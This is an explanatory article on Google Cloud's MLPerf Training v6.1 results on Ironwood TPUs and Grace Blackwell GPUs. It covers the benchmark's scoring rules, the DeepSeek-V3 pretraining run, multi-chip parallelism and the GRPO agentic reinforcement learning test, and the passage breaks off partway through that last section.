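# Google's MLPerf Training v6.1 results on Ironwood TPUs and Blackwell GPUs

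## What Google published and how MLPerf Training keeps score

Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, published ten results in MLPerf Training v6.1 on 16 November 2026. MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a computer system takes to train an AI model to a fixed level of quality. The MLCommons consortium runs it and releases new results about twice a year. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies enter to show customers what their machines can do.

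Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's output. Companies do this on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Ironwood is the seventh generation. Google's cloud also rents out NVIDIA hardware, including Grace Blackwell systems, which combine NVIDIA's Grace processors with its Blackwell GPUs. In the summary of its announcement, Google (2026) describes the ten results as spanning Ironwood and Grace Blackwell.

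Some early coverage attributed all ten results to Ironwood, crediting Google's chip with times set on NVIDIA's. Two Chinese news items made this mistake, 东方财富网's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) and 格隆汇's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026). Their shared headline translates as "Google Cloud published ten test results for the seventh-generation Ironwood TPU". They are hardly independent sources, since their wording is almost identical and the earlier one credits a news agency, Cailian. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) agrees with Google's summary, listing Google Cloud among the companies that entered on NVIDIA hardware.

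Two of the ten results stand out. In one, 8,192 Ironwood chips finished training a model in 1.70 minutes. The model was probably DeepSeek-V3, the largest in the suite, given the number of chips. In the other, 640 Ironwood chips took 18.02 minutes on MLPerf's first test of agentic reinforcement learning, according to 东方财富网.

| Benchmark | Chip | Number of chips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 |
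| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Ironwood | 640 | 18.02 |
| Eight other results (not found) | Include all the Grace Blackwell runs | not found | not found |

The v6.1 suite has seven tests, so at least three of Google's ten results must repeat a test on a different chip or with a different number of chips.

### The rules

MLCommons grew out of the MLPerf benchmarks, which began in 2018. It now has more than 125 members and affiliates, according to its release for the previous round, v6.0 (MLCommons, 2026). The *MLPerf Training* working group writes the rules and a reference implementation for each test, a working program that fixes which model everyone has to train. The group recruits experts from across the industry, so the people who write the tests often work for companies that submit results. The same is true of MLPerf Inference, which measures how fast trained models answer requests. One of its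 working group's co-chairs is an engineer at Dell, a regular entrant, according to Kim in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

MLPerf Training scores a system by its time to train, which is the number of wall-clock minutes it needs to bring a model to the target quality set for each test. For one of the language tests, Llama 2 70B LoRA, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* gives the target as a cross-entropy loss of 0.925. Cross-entropy loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, which it receives in short pieces called tokens. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. An average loss of 0.925 over many tokens means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.925), or about 40%.

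Operations per second and data throughput are easier to measure than training time, but a system can raise both without training a model any sooner. Suppose a chip stores each number in four bits instead of eight and so finishes every training step in half the time. The lower precision may slow the model's learning. If the model then needs 30% more steps (an invented figure), training is 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5, times as fast rather than twice as fast. Adding chips can have a similar effect, because a very large system usually processes more data at each step, and the model may then need more data in total to reach the same quality.

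Time to train reflects both effects. This matters now because entrants in v6.0 used several different four-bit methods. Pavan Yalamanchili, a co-chair of the working group, argued in the MLCommons release that the accuracy threshold reveals the differences in performance between them.

MLPerf Training has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model as the reference implementation, though they may rewrite the software to suit their own chips. MLCommons intends this division for "apples-to-apples" comparison of hardware and software. The open division allows different models, which leaves room for new ideas but prevents direct comparison of chips.

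A separate label shows whether customers can get the system. "Available" systems contain only components that anyone can buy, or rent in the cloud. "Preview" systems have to qualify as Available by the next round. Experimental and in-house machines go under "Research, Development, or Internal". Ironwood seems to clearly qualify as Available, since insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) reported in November 2025 that the chip would reach all cloud customers within weeks. Google entered its sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, as Preview in the November 2024 round, which AIwire's *New MLPerf Training v4.1 Benchmarks Highlight Industry’s Focus on New Systems* (2024) covered.

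Submissions also go through peer review, in which other entrants can examine the code and logs and raise objections. MLCommons links to the code behind each result. It sometimes corrects or invalidates results after publication, and it keeps a public log of these changes. Shadi Saba, an executive at the cloud company CoreWeave, told Kim that MLPerf's great strength is that others can verify and reproduce the results. CoreWeave is an entrant, but the published code partly supports the claim.

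The review covers only the submitted runs. Alongside its official v6.1 times, NVIDIA (2026) published faster ones for three of the tests, from reruns with newer software, and labelled them unverified. Companies' statements about their own entries also call for caution, because they can include promotional language that readers can't check as they can the training times. MLCommons collects these statements in a companion document. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the server maker ASUSTeK called its own results "outstanding".

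### From several runs to one score

The time the same machine takes to reach the target varies from run to run because training involves chance, for example in the order of the training data. MLCommons therefore requires several runs of each test, drops the fastest and the slowest, and averages the rest.

In an invented example, a system trains the same model five times and takes 1.66, 1.69, 1.70, 1.71 and 1.80 minutes. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the other three, for a score of 1.70 minutes. The average of all five would be 1.71 minutes because the slowest run would raise it.

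The number of runs a company needs depends on the test. Dell listed the minimum for each test in an earlier round, and AMD's instructions for reproducing its v5.1 entry specify ten runs of Llama 2 70B LoRA. If a system uses the same settings as the reference implementation but reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than expected, MLCommons scales the result to the expected number.

MLCommons estimates the remaining noise in scores at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging tests and ±5% for the others. For a score of 1.70 minutes, 5% is about five seconds, which gives a range of 1.62 to 1.79 minutes. If a rival scored 1.75 minutes, the difference would be too small to show with confidence that its system was slower. The rival's score has the same percentage error, so the two ranges stop overlapping only when its time exceeds about 1.88 minutes, a gap of more than 10%.

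That is a strict test, since the two errors would have to fall in opposite directions, but MLCommons does not define its 5% precisely enough for a finer calculation. As a working rule, a lead of 2% or 3% in one of the language tests means very little, and a lead of 20% is probably real. When one system takes half as long as another, noise is not a plausible explanation.

### The seven tests in v6.1

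Four of the seven tests involve pretraining or fine-tuning a language model, and the other three cover reinforcement learning, images and recommendations. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of it. Fine-tuning adapts a model that has already been trained to a narrower job.

- DeepSeek-V3 671B is the large pretraining test, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, on any given token. This design is called a mixture of experts: a small "router" inside the model sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and leaves the others idle.
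- Qwen3.5 397B GRPO is the agentic reinforcement learning test. The model attempts coding tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is the method that compares each attempt with others at the same task.
- gpt-oss 20B is a small mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, with 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion work on each token. MLCommons designed the test for organizations that cannot afford the largest runs, and a single machine with eight GPUs can complete it.
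- Llama 2 70B LoRA fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta on long government reports. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones, which makes this a short test.
- Llama 3.1 8B pretrains a much smaller Meta model. It is "dense", meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token.
- FLUX.1 trains an image generator of 11.9 billion parameters, a size that insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) gave when the test was new. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step.
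- DLRMv4 trains a recommender, the kind of model that decides which products, posts or advertisements to show a particular person.

None of these runs produces a finished commercial model, which is why a run can take only a few minutes even for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. For gpt-oss 20B, MLCommons says it picked a "representative sliver" of the full training process to keep the cost of entry down.

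Five of the seven tests carried over from v6.0 in June 2026. NVIDIA's list of tests for that round also included Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, and DLRM-dcnv2, an older recommender. Neither is in v6.1, which adds Qwen3.5 397B GRPO and DLRMv4.

With Llama 3.1 405B gone, the only dense language models left in the suite are the 8-billion-parameter one and the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning job. The largest pretraining test and the reinforcement learning test now both use a mixture of experts. MLCommons had already moved in this direction in June, when it added DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss 20B. Shriya Rishab, another co-chair of the working group, said then that all the major new generative models of the past two years had used this kind of sparse computation. The suite is now more like the work that AI companies do, but nobody can trace a chip's progress from June to November on the two dropped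 tests, and the two new ones have no earlier results for comparison.

### Who entered, and what they left out

NVIDIA counts 20 partner organizations that entered v6.1 on its hardware, though Koparkar names only 19. They include cloud companies such as Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius and Google Cloud, server makers such as Dell, HPE, Cisco and Supermicro, and the University of Florida. According to NVIDIA's technical account, 80% of closed-division submissions ran on NVIDIA chips; the other 20% include Google's Ironwood entries.

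For comparison, 24 organizations, including AMD, Fujitsu and Google, entered the June round with 95 different systems and 13 kinds of accelerator. insideHPC listed 20 entrants for the round before that, in November 2025, and Google was not among them. Google announced that same month that Ironwood would soon be generally available.

Entering MLPerf is voluntary, and companies that enter choose which tests to run and how many chips to use on each. Only NVIDIA's hardware appeared in all seven v6.1 tests, so Ironwood is missing from at least one.

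Companies may skip a benchmark because tuning a large system for it ties up engineers and expensive machines. XPU.pub's *Nvidia and Google Train to Win* (2024) explained Intel's absence from the November 2024 round by noting that few customers bought its Gaudi chips for training, so the effort was more useful elsewhere. The article also took AMD's absence as a sign that training was not the company's focus. If so, that soon changed, because AMD entered both of the rounds that MLCommons published in November 2025 and June 2026.

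A company also has a strong incentive to withhold a poor result, and it can time its system in private before deciding whether to submit. Outsiders can't distinguish a withheld result from one that is missing for other reasons. When Google left Ironwood out of MLPerf Inference v6.0 earlier in 2026, Kim mentioned its absence in the headline. AMD did not submit a result for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in that round, and a representative said only that the company intended to do so in future. Readers can't infer from either absence how fast the chip would have been.

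In MLPerf, "fastest" means fastest among the systems submitted, which limits any ranking drawn from the results. NVIDIA held the best time on every test in June, but Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark* pointed out that several of the largest tests had no competing submission. An unopposed win shows that NVIDIA's system works at that scale and how long it takes, but not whether a rival would have been slower.

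Letting submitters choose a system's size also makes results harder to compare, because MLPerf ranks systems by training time without adjusting for the number of chips. A company with 10,000 accelerators can beat one with 1,000 better ones. A comparison is reliable only when both entries are in the closed division, run the same test, use similar numbers of chips, and differ by well over the 5% error.

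## The 1.70-minute run on 8,192 Ironwood TPUs

Google's 1.70-minute run was almost certainly on DeepSeek-V3 671B, the only very large pretraining test in the round. This is an inference from several facts. 东方财富网 summarized Google's post as covering "frontier pretraining", which fits none of the other tests well. Google also chose DeepSeek-V3 for its v6.0 entry in June, which used NVIDIA GPUs, and explained in the MLCommons companion document that the model resembles those its customers rely on. Schilling (2026) wrote in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1* that NVIDIA had scaled to 10,240 GPUs and that Google was keeping pace, and NVIDIA used those GPUs for DeepSeek-V3.

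The June times also suggest that the 1.70-minute run was DeepSeek-V3. The best DeepSeek-V3 time in June was 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, so 1.70 minutes on the same number of chips five months later is about what one would expect. In the list of fastest v6.0 results from NVIDIA, no other test that carried over into v6.1 used more than 1,024 GPUs. Llama 2 70B LoRA took only 0.4 minutes on 512 GPUs, so 1.70 minutes on 8,192 chips would have been a poor result to publish.

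If the inference is right, Google's was not the fastest DeepSeek-V3 time of the round, because NVIDIA's 10,240-GPU run beat it.

### What the chips had to do

In each training step, the system processes a batch of text, calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the loss, and then updates all the parameters once. A run of this benchmark starts with a model that DeepSeek has already trained and consists of a short series of these steps.

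MLCommons (2026) chose that starting point because, early in training, the router in a mixture of experts sends too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. This early phase took up about half of the benchmark's running time, although it would be a tiny part of a real training run. Starting from DeepSeek's released parameters avoids most of it.

The benchmark's text comes from C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages, and entrants split it into tokens with a list of about 128,000 text pieces that matches Llama 3's. DeepSeek had trained its model with a different list, so the router still distributed tokens badly when training started from the released parameters. MLCommons therefore trained the released model for 50 steps on the new tokens and gave everyone the result as the official starting point. The load is now balanced across the experts for more than 98% of a run.

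The clock stops when the model reaches a cross-entropy loss of 3.6 on text held back from training. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 2.7%. This is much better than guessing evenly among 128,000 tokens, which would give a loss of ln 128,000, or about 11.8, but it is still an undemanding target for a model of this size. The likely reason is the change of tokens, which means the model has to relearn which number stands for which piece of text.

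Entrants have little freedom over the training method. Each sequence of text is 4,096 tokens long, and each batch must contain at least 15,360 sequences. DeepSeek's own batches peaked at that size, and MLCommons aims for a range of about 15,000 to 18,000. The batch size *B* then fixes the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move in each step:

learning rate = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(*B* ÷ 16,384)

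Entrants also may not cap the number of tokens that an expert accepts, so the system must handle however many the router sends. A cap would save memory when the router overloads an expert, but the model would skip some of the computation.

### Why this is not training DeepSeek-V3 in minutes

DeepSeek trained the original model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips. Google's run used about 232 chip-hours (8,192 × 1.70 ÷ 60), roughly one twelve-thousandth as many. An Ironwood chip is newer and faster than an H800, but even if it were ten times as fast, DeepSeek's training would still have used more than a thousand times as much compute as the benchmark run.

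NVIDIA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much text a run covers. With its June software, NVIDIA measured 6,338 tokens per second on each GB300 GPU when training this model. In v6.1, a system with 1,024 of these GPUs reached the target in 8.03 minutes. At the June speed, that run would cover about 3.1 billion tokens, or about 1/4,700 of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion. That is about 50 steps at the minimum batch size of 63 million tokens.

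The estimate could easily be off by a fifth or more, because NVIDIA's software changed between June and November and the measured time also includes the checks on the loss. If Google needed a similar number of steps, each step took about two seconds on its 8,192 chips.

### The chip and its network

*Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a presentation by Google engineers at the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, reports that each chip can perform 4,614 trillion operations per second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. The slides list no speed for other formats, but chips of this kind usually do 16-bit arithmetic at half the eight-bit rate, which would be about 2,300 trillion operations per second.

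Each chip has 192 GiB of fast memory, which it can read at up to 7.3 terabytes per second. Its links to other chips carry 1.2 terabytes per second, about a sixth as much. Google can link up to 9,216 chips into a group called a superpod, in which any chip can directly address the memory of any other.

| | One chip | 8,192 chips | Full superpod (9,216 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 operations per second | 4,614 trillion | 37.8 quintillion | 42.5 quintillion |
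| Fast memory | 192 GiB | 1.57 petabytes | 1.77 petabytes |

An Ironwood superpod has 9,216 chips, so Google could have run the whole 8,192-chip job inside one. By contrast, NVIDIA's largest systems have to combine two kinds of network. Fast NVLink connections join the 72 GPUs in each rack, and Ethernet or InfiniBand carries traffic between racks.

Ironwood's chips are connected in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip links directly to six neighbours and the links from each edge wrap around to the opposite edge. Copper cables connect chips within a rack. Optical fibres and switches connect the racks, which lets Google assemble groups of different shapes and work around broken machines.

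A message to a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. If the 8,192 chips formed a grid of 16 × 16 × 32, a message between two random chips would cross about 16 links on average and 32 at most. Within a block of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, it would cross at most nine, so engineers have good reason to keep chips that exchange a lot of data close together.

The links are also slow relative to the chip's arithmetic. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, by Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues, gives a ratio of about 11,500 operations for every byte that a chip can move along one dimension of the grid. This matches the hardware figures, since 4,614 trillion operations per second divided by a third of 1.2 terabytes per second is 11,535. Unless a chip does thousands of operations with each byte it receives, its arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data.

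### One training step on 8,192 chips

With the minimum batch, each chip gets 7,680 tokens, or slightly fewer than two sequences. A batch of 16,384 sequences, also within the range MLCommons intends, would give each chip exactly two. Dividing the batch this way is called data parallelism, and it is the simplest way to use many chips.

The chips have to divide the model as well as the text, because the model is far too large to fit on one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Some of that holds the parameter and its gradient (the direction and size of the change the parameter needs), and most holds running totals from earlier steps. For 671 billion parameters, that comes to 10.7 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of 50 Ironwood chips.

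Jajoo and colleagues generally prefer fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each chip stores a small slice of every layer. Just before a layer runs, the chips send each other their slices so that each one briefly has the complete layer. Each chip then discards the slices it received.

Google is very unlikely to have relied on FSDP alone for this run. Every chip would have to receive nearly all 671 billion parameters during the forward pass and again during the backward pass. At two bytes per parameter, that is 1.34 terabytes each time, which would take at least 1.1 seconds over Ironwood's links. Combining the gradients would take about as long as one of these transfers. The total would be more than three seconds, but the whole step seems to have lasted about two. Based on NVIDIA's figures, each token requires about 260 billion operations, so an Ironwood chip at peak FP8 speed could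 process its 7,680 tokens in less than half a second. Eight-bit numbers would cut the traffic by up to half, but communication would still take far longer than computation.

The alternative is to leave the experts where they are and send the tokens to them, which engineers call expert parallelism. In MLCommons' reference implementation, a group of 64 GPUs shares the experts of each layer. If Google used groups of the same size, its 8,192 chips would have formed 128 groups, each with a full set of experts. A step would then go roughly as follows:

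1. Each chip takes its sequences and turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers.
2. In the attention part of each layer, the model updates each token's list using the earlier tokens in the same sequence. The whole sequence is on one chip, so this needs little communication about the text.
3. The router chooses a few experts for each token.
4. The chips send each token's numbers to the chips that hold its experts. Every chip in the group may have tokens for every other chip, so engineers call this an all-to-all exchange.
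5. The experts process the tokens, and a second all-to-all exchange returns the results.
6. After the last layer, the chips calculate the loss and go back through the layers in reverse order to work out the gradients. Each expert layer needs two more exchanges on the way back.
7. The 128 groups combine their gradients, and every chip updates the parameters it stores.

Sending tokens requires much less data transfer than sending parameters. With round figures close to DeepSeek-V3's own (7 kilobytes per token, eight experts per token, 60 layers and four exchanges per layer), each chip sends about 100 gigabytes per step, compared with several terabytes under FSDP.

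Timing is the harder problem because the experts can't start until their tokens arrive. NVIDIA points out that the exchange happens in every expert layer of every step, so small delays add up. With 60 layers, each step has 240 exchanges, and a one-millisecond delay in each would add 0.24 seconds, or 12% of a two-second step.

Uneven routing makes the delays worse because every chip in a group has to wait for the one with the most popular expert. DeepSeek-V3 counters this by giving each expert a bias, a small adjustment that changes during training to steer tokens from busy experts to idle ones. The reference implementation also limits how far tokens travel by spreading the 64 GPUs over eight machines and sending each token to at most four of those machines.

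When Jajoo and colleagues at Google trained a 110-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 64 Ironwood chips, they first tried combining expert parallelism with FSDP. The all-to-all exchange became a bottleneck they could not remove, and FSDP alone was faster. DeepSeek-V3 is six times larger, and its parameters take far longer to move across 8,192 chips, which favors expert parallelism. Either Google's engineers have since made the exchange faster, or they found a combination of methods that kept it tolerable.

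To reduce the time lost to communication, Ironwood has separate processors, called SparseCores, that can manage data exchanges while the main cores keep calculating. For the 110-billion-parameter model, moving communication to the SparseCores shortened each step by 15%. NVIDIA has software for the same purpose. In its June entry, NVIDIA overlapped nearly all of the all-to-all traffic with other work, which made training about 8% faster.

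In the last part of the step, the groups average their gradients. Each group has calculated gradients from its own text only, so the 128 copies of each expert would become different if every group applied only its own. With the model divided among 64 chips, each chip has gradients for about 10.5 billion parameters, or 21 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In a standard averaging method, each chip sends roughly twice this amount, which would take at least 35 milliseconds over Ironwood's links.

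### Why twice as many chips do not halve the time

If Google doubled the number of chips, the 21 gigabytes of gradients would stay the same. There would be twice as many groups, and each chip would process half as much text, but it would still have to average the gradients for all the parameters it stores. Communication therefore takes up more of each step as a system grows.

The June results on NVIDIA's chips show the effect. CoreWeave gave three DeepSeek-V3 times in the MLCommons document, all on GB300 systems, and Wccftech listed two for the older GB200. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of chips increases, so it is 100% if twice as many chips finish in half the time.

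| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Efficiency of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 | |
| GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 90% |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 76% |
| GB200 | 4,096 | 4.38 | |
| GB200 | 8,192 | 3.34 | 66% |

CoreWeave called its scaling "near-linear", which is fair for the first doubling but generous for the second, when adding 4,096 GPUs saved 64 seconds. Smaller systems scale more efficiently. NVIDIA reported efficiency above 97% when it went from 256 to 1,024 GPUs with Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

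Most of the loss fits a simple formula in which a run on *N* chips takes *a* + *b* ÷ *N* minutes, where *a* is the time that stays the same regardless of the number of chips and *b* is the work they can share. CoreWeave's first two times give *a* = 0.64 minutes and *b* ÷ *N* = 4.90 minutes on 2,048 GPUs. The formula predicts 1.87 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, but the actual time was 2.02 minutes. Some of the overhead probably grew with the system, although the gap is not much larger than the noise in MLPerf scores. If the formula held, adding more GPUs could never bring the time below 0.64 minutes.

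Dividing the model by layers also leaves chips idle, which matters mainly for NVIDIA's systems. In pipeline parallelism, one set of chips handles the first few layers, then passes its results to a second set, and so on. The later stages sit idle until the first results reach them, and the early stages run out of work at the end. With *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. With 8 stages and 64 pieces, that is 10%. If the same batch is split across four times as many pipelines, each gets only 16 pieces, and the idle time rises to 30%.

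The stages also need to take the same amount of time, since the slowest one holds up the rest. This is difficult with DeepSeek-V3 because its first three layers have no experts and its last stage has extra work predicting tokens. For its June entry, NVIDIA reduced the imbalance to less than 1% and gained about 4% in speed.

A bigger batch might ease these problems by giving every chip more to do between exchanges, but a model learns less from each additional sequence in a batch. Averaging over more text makes the gradient more accurate, but once it is fairly accurate, more text barely changes it. The learning-rate rule reflects this, raising the learning rate by only 41% when the batch doubles. If the number of steps fell by the same factor, from 50 to about 35, the system would have to process 41% more text to reach the target. Twice as many chips would then make training at most 1.41 times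 as fast, even with perfect communication.

The minimum batch size favours very large systems. MLCommons found in tests that the model also trains efficiently with batches of 512 to 2,048 sequences, but set a higher minimum, partly to match DeepSeek's own training. With a batch of 2,048, each sequence would have had to be shared by four Ironwood chips. A company with a few hundred chips gains much less from the rule, since it could keep them busy with a smaller batch.

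One Ironwood result isn't enough to determine how much of the 1.70 minutes was spent on communication. That would require a second DeepSeek-V3 run on a different number of chips.

### Software and number format

MLCommons built the reference implementation with NVIDIA's software, so Google had to reproduce the test for its own chips. Google usually does this with JAX, a Python library for writing a model's mathematics, and XLA, a compiler that turns the result into instructions for the chip. MaxText is Google's open-source code for training language models with JAX. Tokamax adds hand-tuned routines for the most demanding calculations, including one that lets experts process different numbers of tokens without padding. Jajoo and colleagues used that routine to shorten each step by 10% in the 110-billion-parameter experiment.

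This is Google's general guidance for Ironwood, and the MLPerf entry may differ from it. The code that MLCommons links to each result would show whether it does, and which number format the run used. Google advertises FP8 in its slides on the chip and mentions no four-bit format, so the run probably used eight-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, or both.

The run processed about 3.1 billion tokens at 260 billion operations per token, so each Ironwood chip performed roughly 970 trillion useful operations per second. That is 21% of the chip's peak speed in FP8 but about 42% of its likely peak in 16-bit arithmetic, so judging how well Google used the chips depends on the number format. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 57.4% of peak on Google's TPUs. Its model had only 7 billion parameters and no experts, so the chips did not have to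 wait for all-to-all exchanges.

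## The agentic reinforcement learning benchmark and Google's run on it

Google's 640-chip result is on the Qwen3.5 397B GRPO benchmark, which tests a stage of training after pretraining. A pretrained model can predict text, but a coding agent also has to decide which file to open, what to change in it, whether to run the program, and how to respond when it fails. AI companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to make these decisions.

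Coding assistants have made this stage commercially important. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) argue in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* that pretraining alone does not explain the assistants' agentic abilities and that reinforcement learning in particular brings them out. They put the combined revenue of the six largest assistants at more than $30 billion a year.

MLPerf Training used to include a reinforcement learning test called MiniGo, in which a small network learned the board game Go by playing against itself. MLCommons dropped it years ago, and in the June 2026 round no test required a system to generate text and then learn from it. Buyers who wanted chips for reinforcement learning could compare only pretraining and fine-tuning times, which are a poor guide because reinforcement learning is such different work.

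### The model, the tasks and the rules

Qwen3.5 397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V3. It uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters, about one in 23, on each token. ModelScope's *Qwen3.5 Best Practices* lists two other features that affect the load on the chips. The model has "hybrid thinking", meaning that it can answer at once or write out its reasoning first, which makes attempts much longer. It also combines full and linear attention. In full attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work and the stored data grow with the length of the text. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead, so long attempts need less computation and memory.

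The run is timed until the model reaches a set accuracy on a coding benchmark. 格隆汇 does not name the benchmark or give the required accuracy, so readers cannot tell from the 18.02 minutes alone how much the model had to improve.

"Agentic" implies that an attempt takes several turns. In this kind of training, the model usually receives a problem and a working copy of some software. It writes a command or a piece of code, a separate program runs it and returns the output, and the model decides on its next step. When the model stops or reaches a limit, tests run on the finished code. The reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

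Coding suits a benchmark because a program can calculate this reward in the same way on every system. If another AI model had to grade the attempts, the training time would also depend on that model's speed and mistakes. Paper Instruments, a company that trains models for office work, reports in *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) that coding has consistently been the largest part of the reinforcement learning mix in recent research.

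Runs end at a target accuracy, which is a noisier measure than the loss used to end runs in the pretraining tests. If the check used 500 problems and the model solved half of them, chance alone could typically move the measured accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points. One run might therefore stop early after a lucky check while another continues for several more updates. Averaging several runs, as MLPerf requires, reduces this problem. Checking also takes longer than in pretraining because the model has to write complete solutions before scoring.

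The closed division's rules have to limit more settings in this benchmark than in pretraining. For gpt-oss 20B, MLCommons lets entrants tune only the batch size, the learning rate, and the initial period over which the learning rate rises. A reinforcement learning run also depends on settings such as the number of attempts per task and the maximum length of an attempt. Shortening that maximum would let an entrant generate attempts faster, but the model might reach the limit before finishing. NVIDIA warns in its instructions for training Qwen3.5 models that if the limit is too low, accuracy can appear to be near zero even though the training figures look normal. It recommends at least 8,192 tokens for reasoning tasks.

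Entrants seem free to choose the software that generates the attempts, since NVIDIA entered with two different programs, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM. Google's run also suggests that the rules allow generation and learning to overlap.

### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. The "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. Wolfe writes in *GRPO++* that most open-source reasoning models were trained with GRPO, and attributes its popularity to its simplicity and efficiency.

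In reinforcement learning, a reward means little on its own. Passing a task that the model nearly always fails should change the model far more than passing an easy one. PPO, an older method, therefore trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the average, so it needs no second network.

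For each task, the model makes *G* attempts, which receive the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. GRPO then gives each attempt an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero.

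| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

A single pass on a hard task gets a far larger advantage than each of seven passes on an easy one. When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero). The model then learns nothing from the group, even though generating the attempts took just as much chip time.

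This waste can be large. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight is useless is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is under 1% for a task the model passes half the time, but 66% for one it passes 5% of the time. The benchmark's tasks therefore have to match the model's ability, and a task that matches at first may become too easy during training. Some training software discards useless groups and generates new ones, which improves each update but takes more time.

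Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in an attempt with a negative one. It skips the output of tools. GRPO doesn't identify which tokens were responsible for the result, so a sensible first step in a failed attempt gets the same advantage as the mistake that caused the failure. This tends to even out over many attempts, because sensible steps appear more often in the attempts that pass.

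To keep an update from changing the model too much, GRPO clips it. For each token, the trainer calculates a ratio *ρ*, the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The update raises the following quantity, averaged over all the tokens:

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it, in an attempt with an advantage of +1.73. Training raises the probability, but once it reaches 12%, the ratio is 1.2 and raising it further brings no gain. If the attempt had failed, training would lower the probability instead, with no further gain below 8%. If the probability of a token in a failed attempt has risen, the "min" keeps the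 penalty unclipped so that training can correct the rise.

The original GRPO, from DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, has two further parts that many users now leave out. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains why the library drops both by default.

One is a division by the attempt's length, which can bias the model towards long wrong answers. With an advantage of −0.58, each token in a failed attempt gets a penalty of 0.00058 if the attempt is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. The bias would also affect a speed test, since longer attempts take more time to generate.

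The other is a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the model being trained. Hugging Face cites several studies that found it unnecessary. Leaving it out also saves hardware, because the penalty requires running every attempt through a second copy of the model with the original parameters. For Qwen3.5 397B, that copy would take 794 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

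### Why the work differs from pretraining

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens of a sequence at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the text one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

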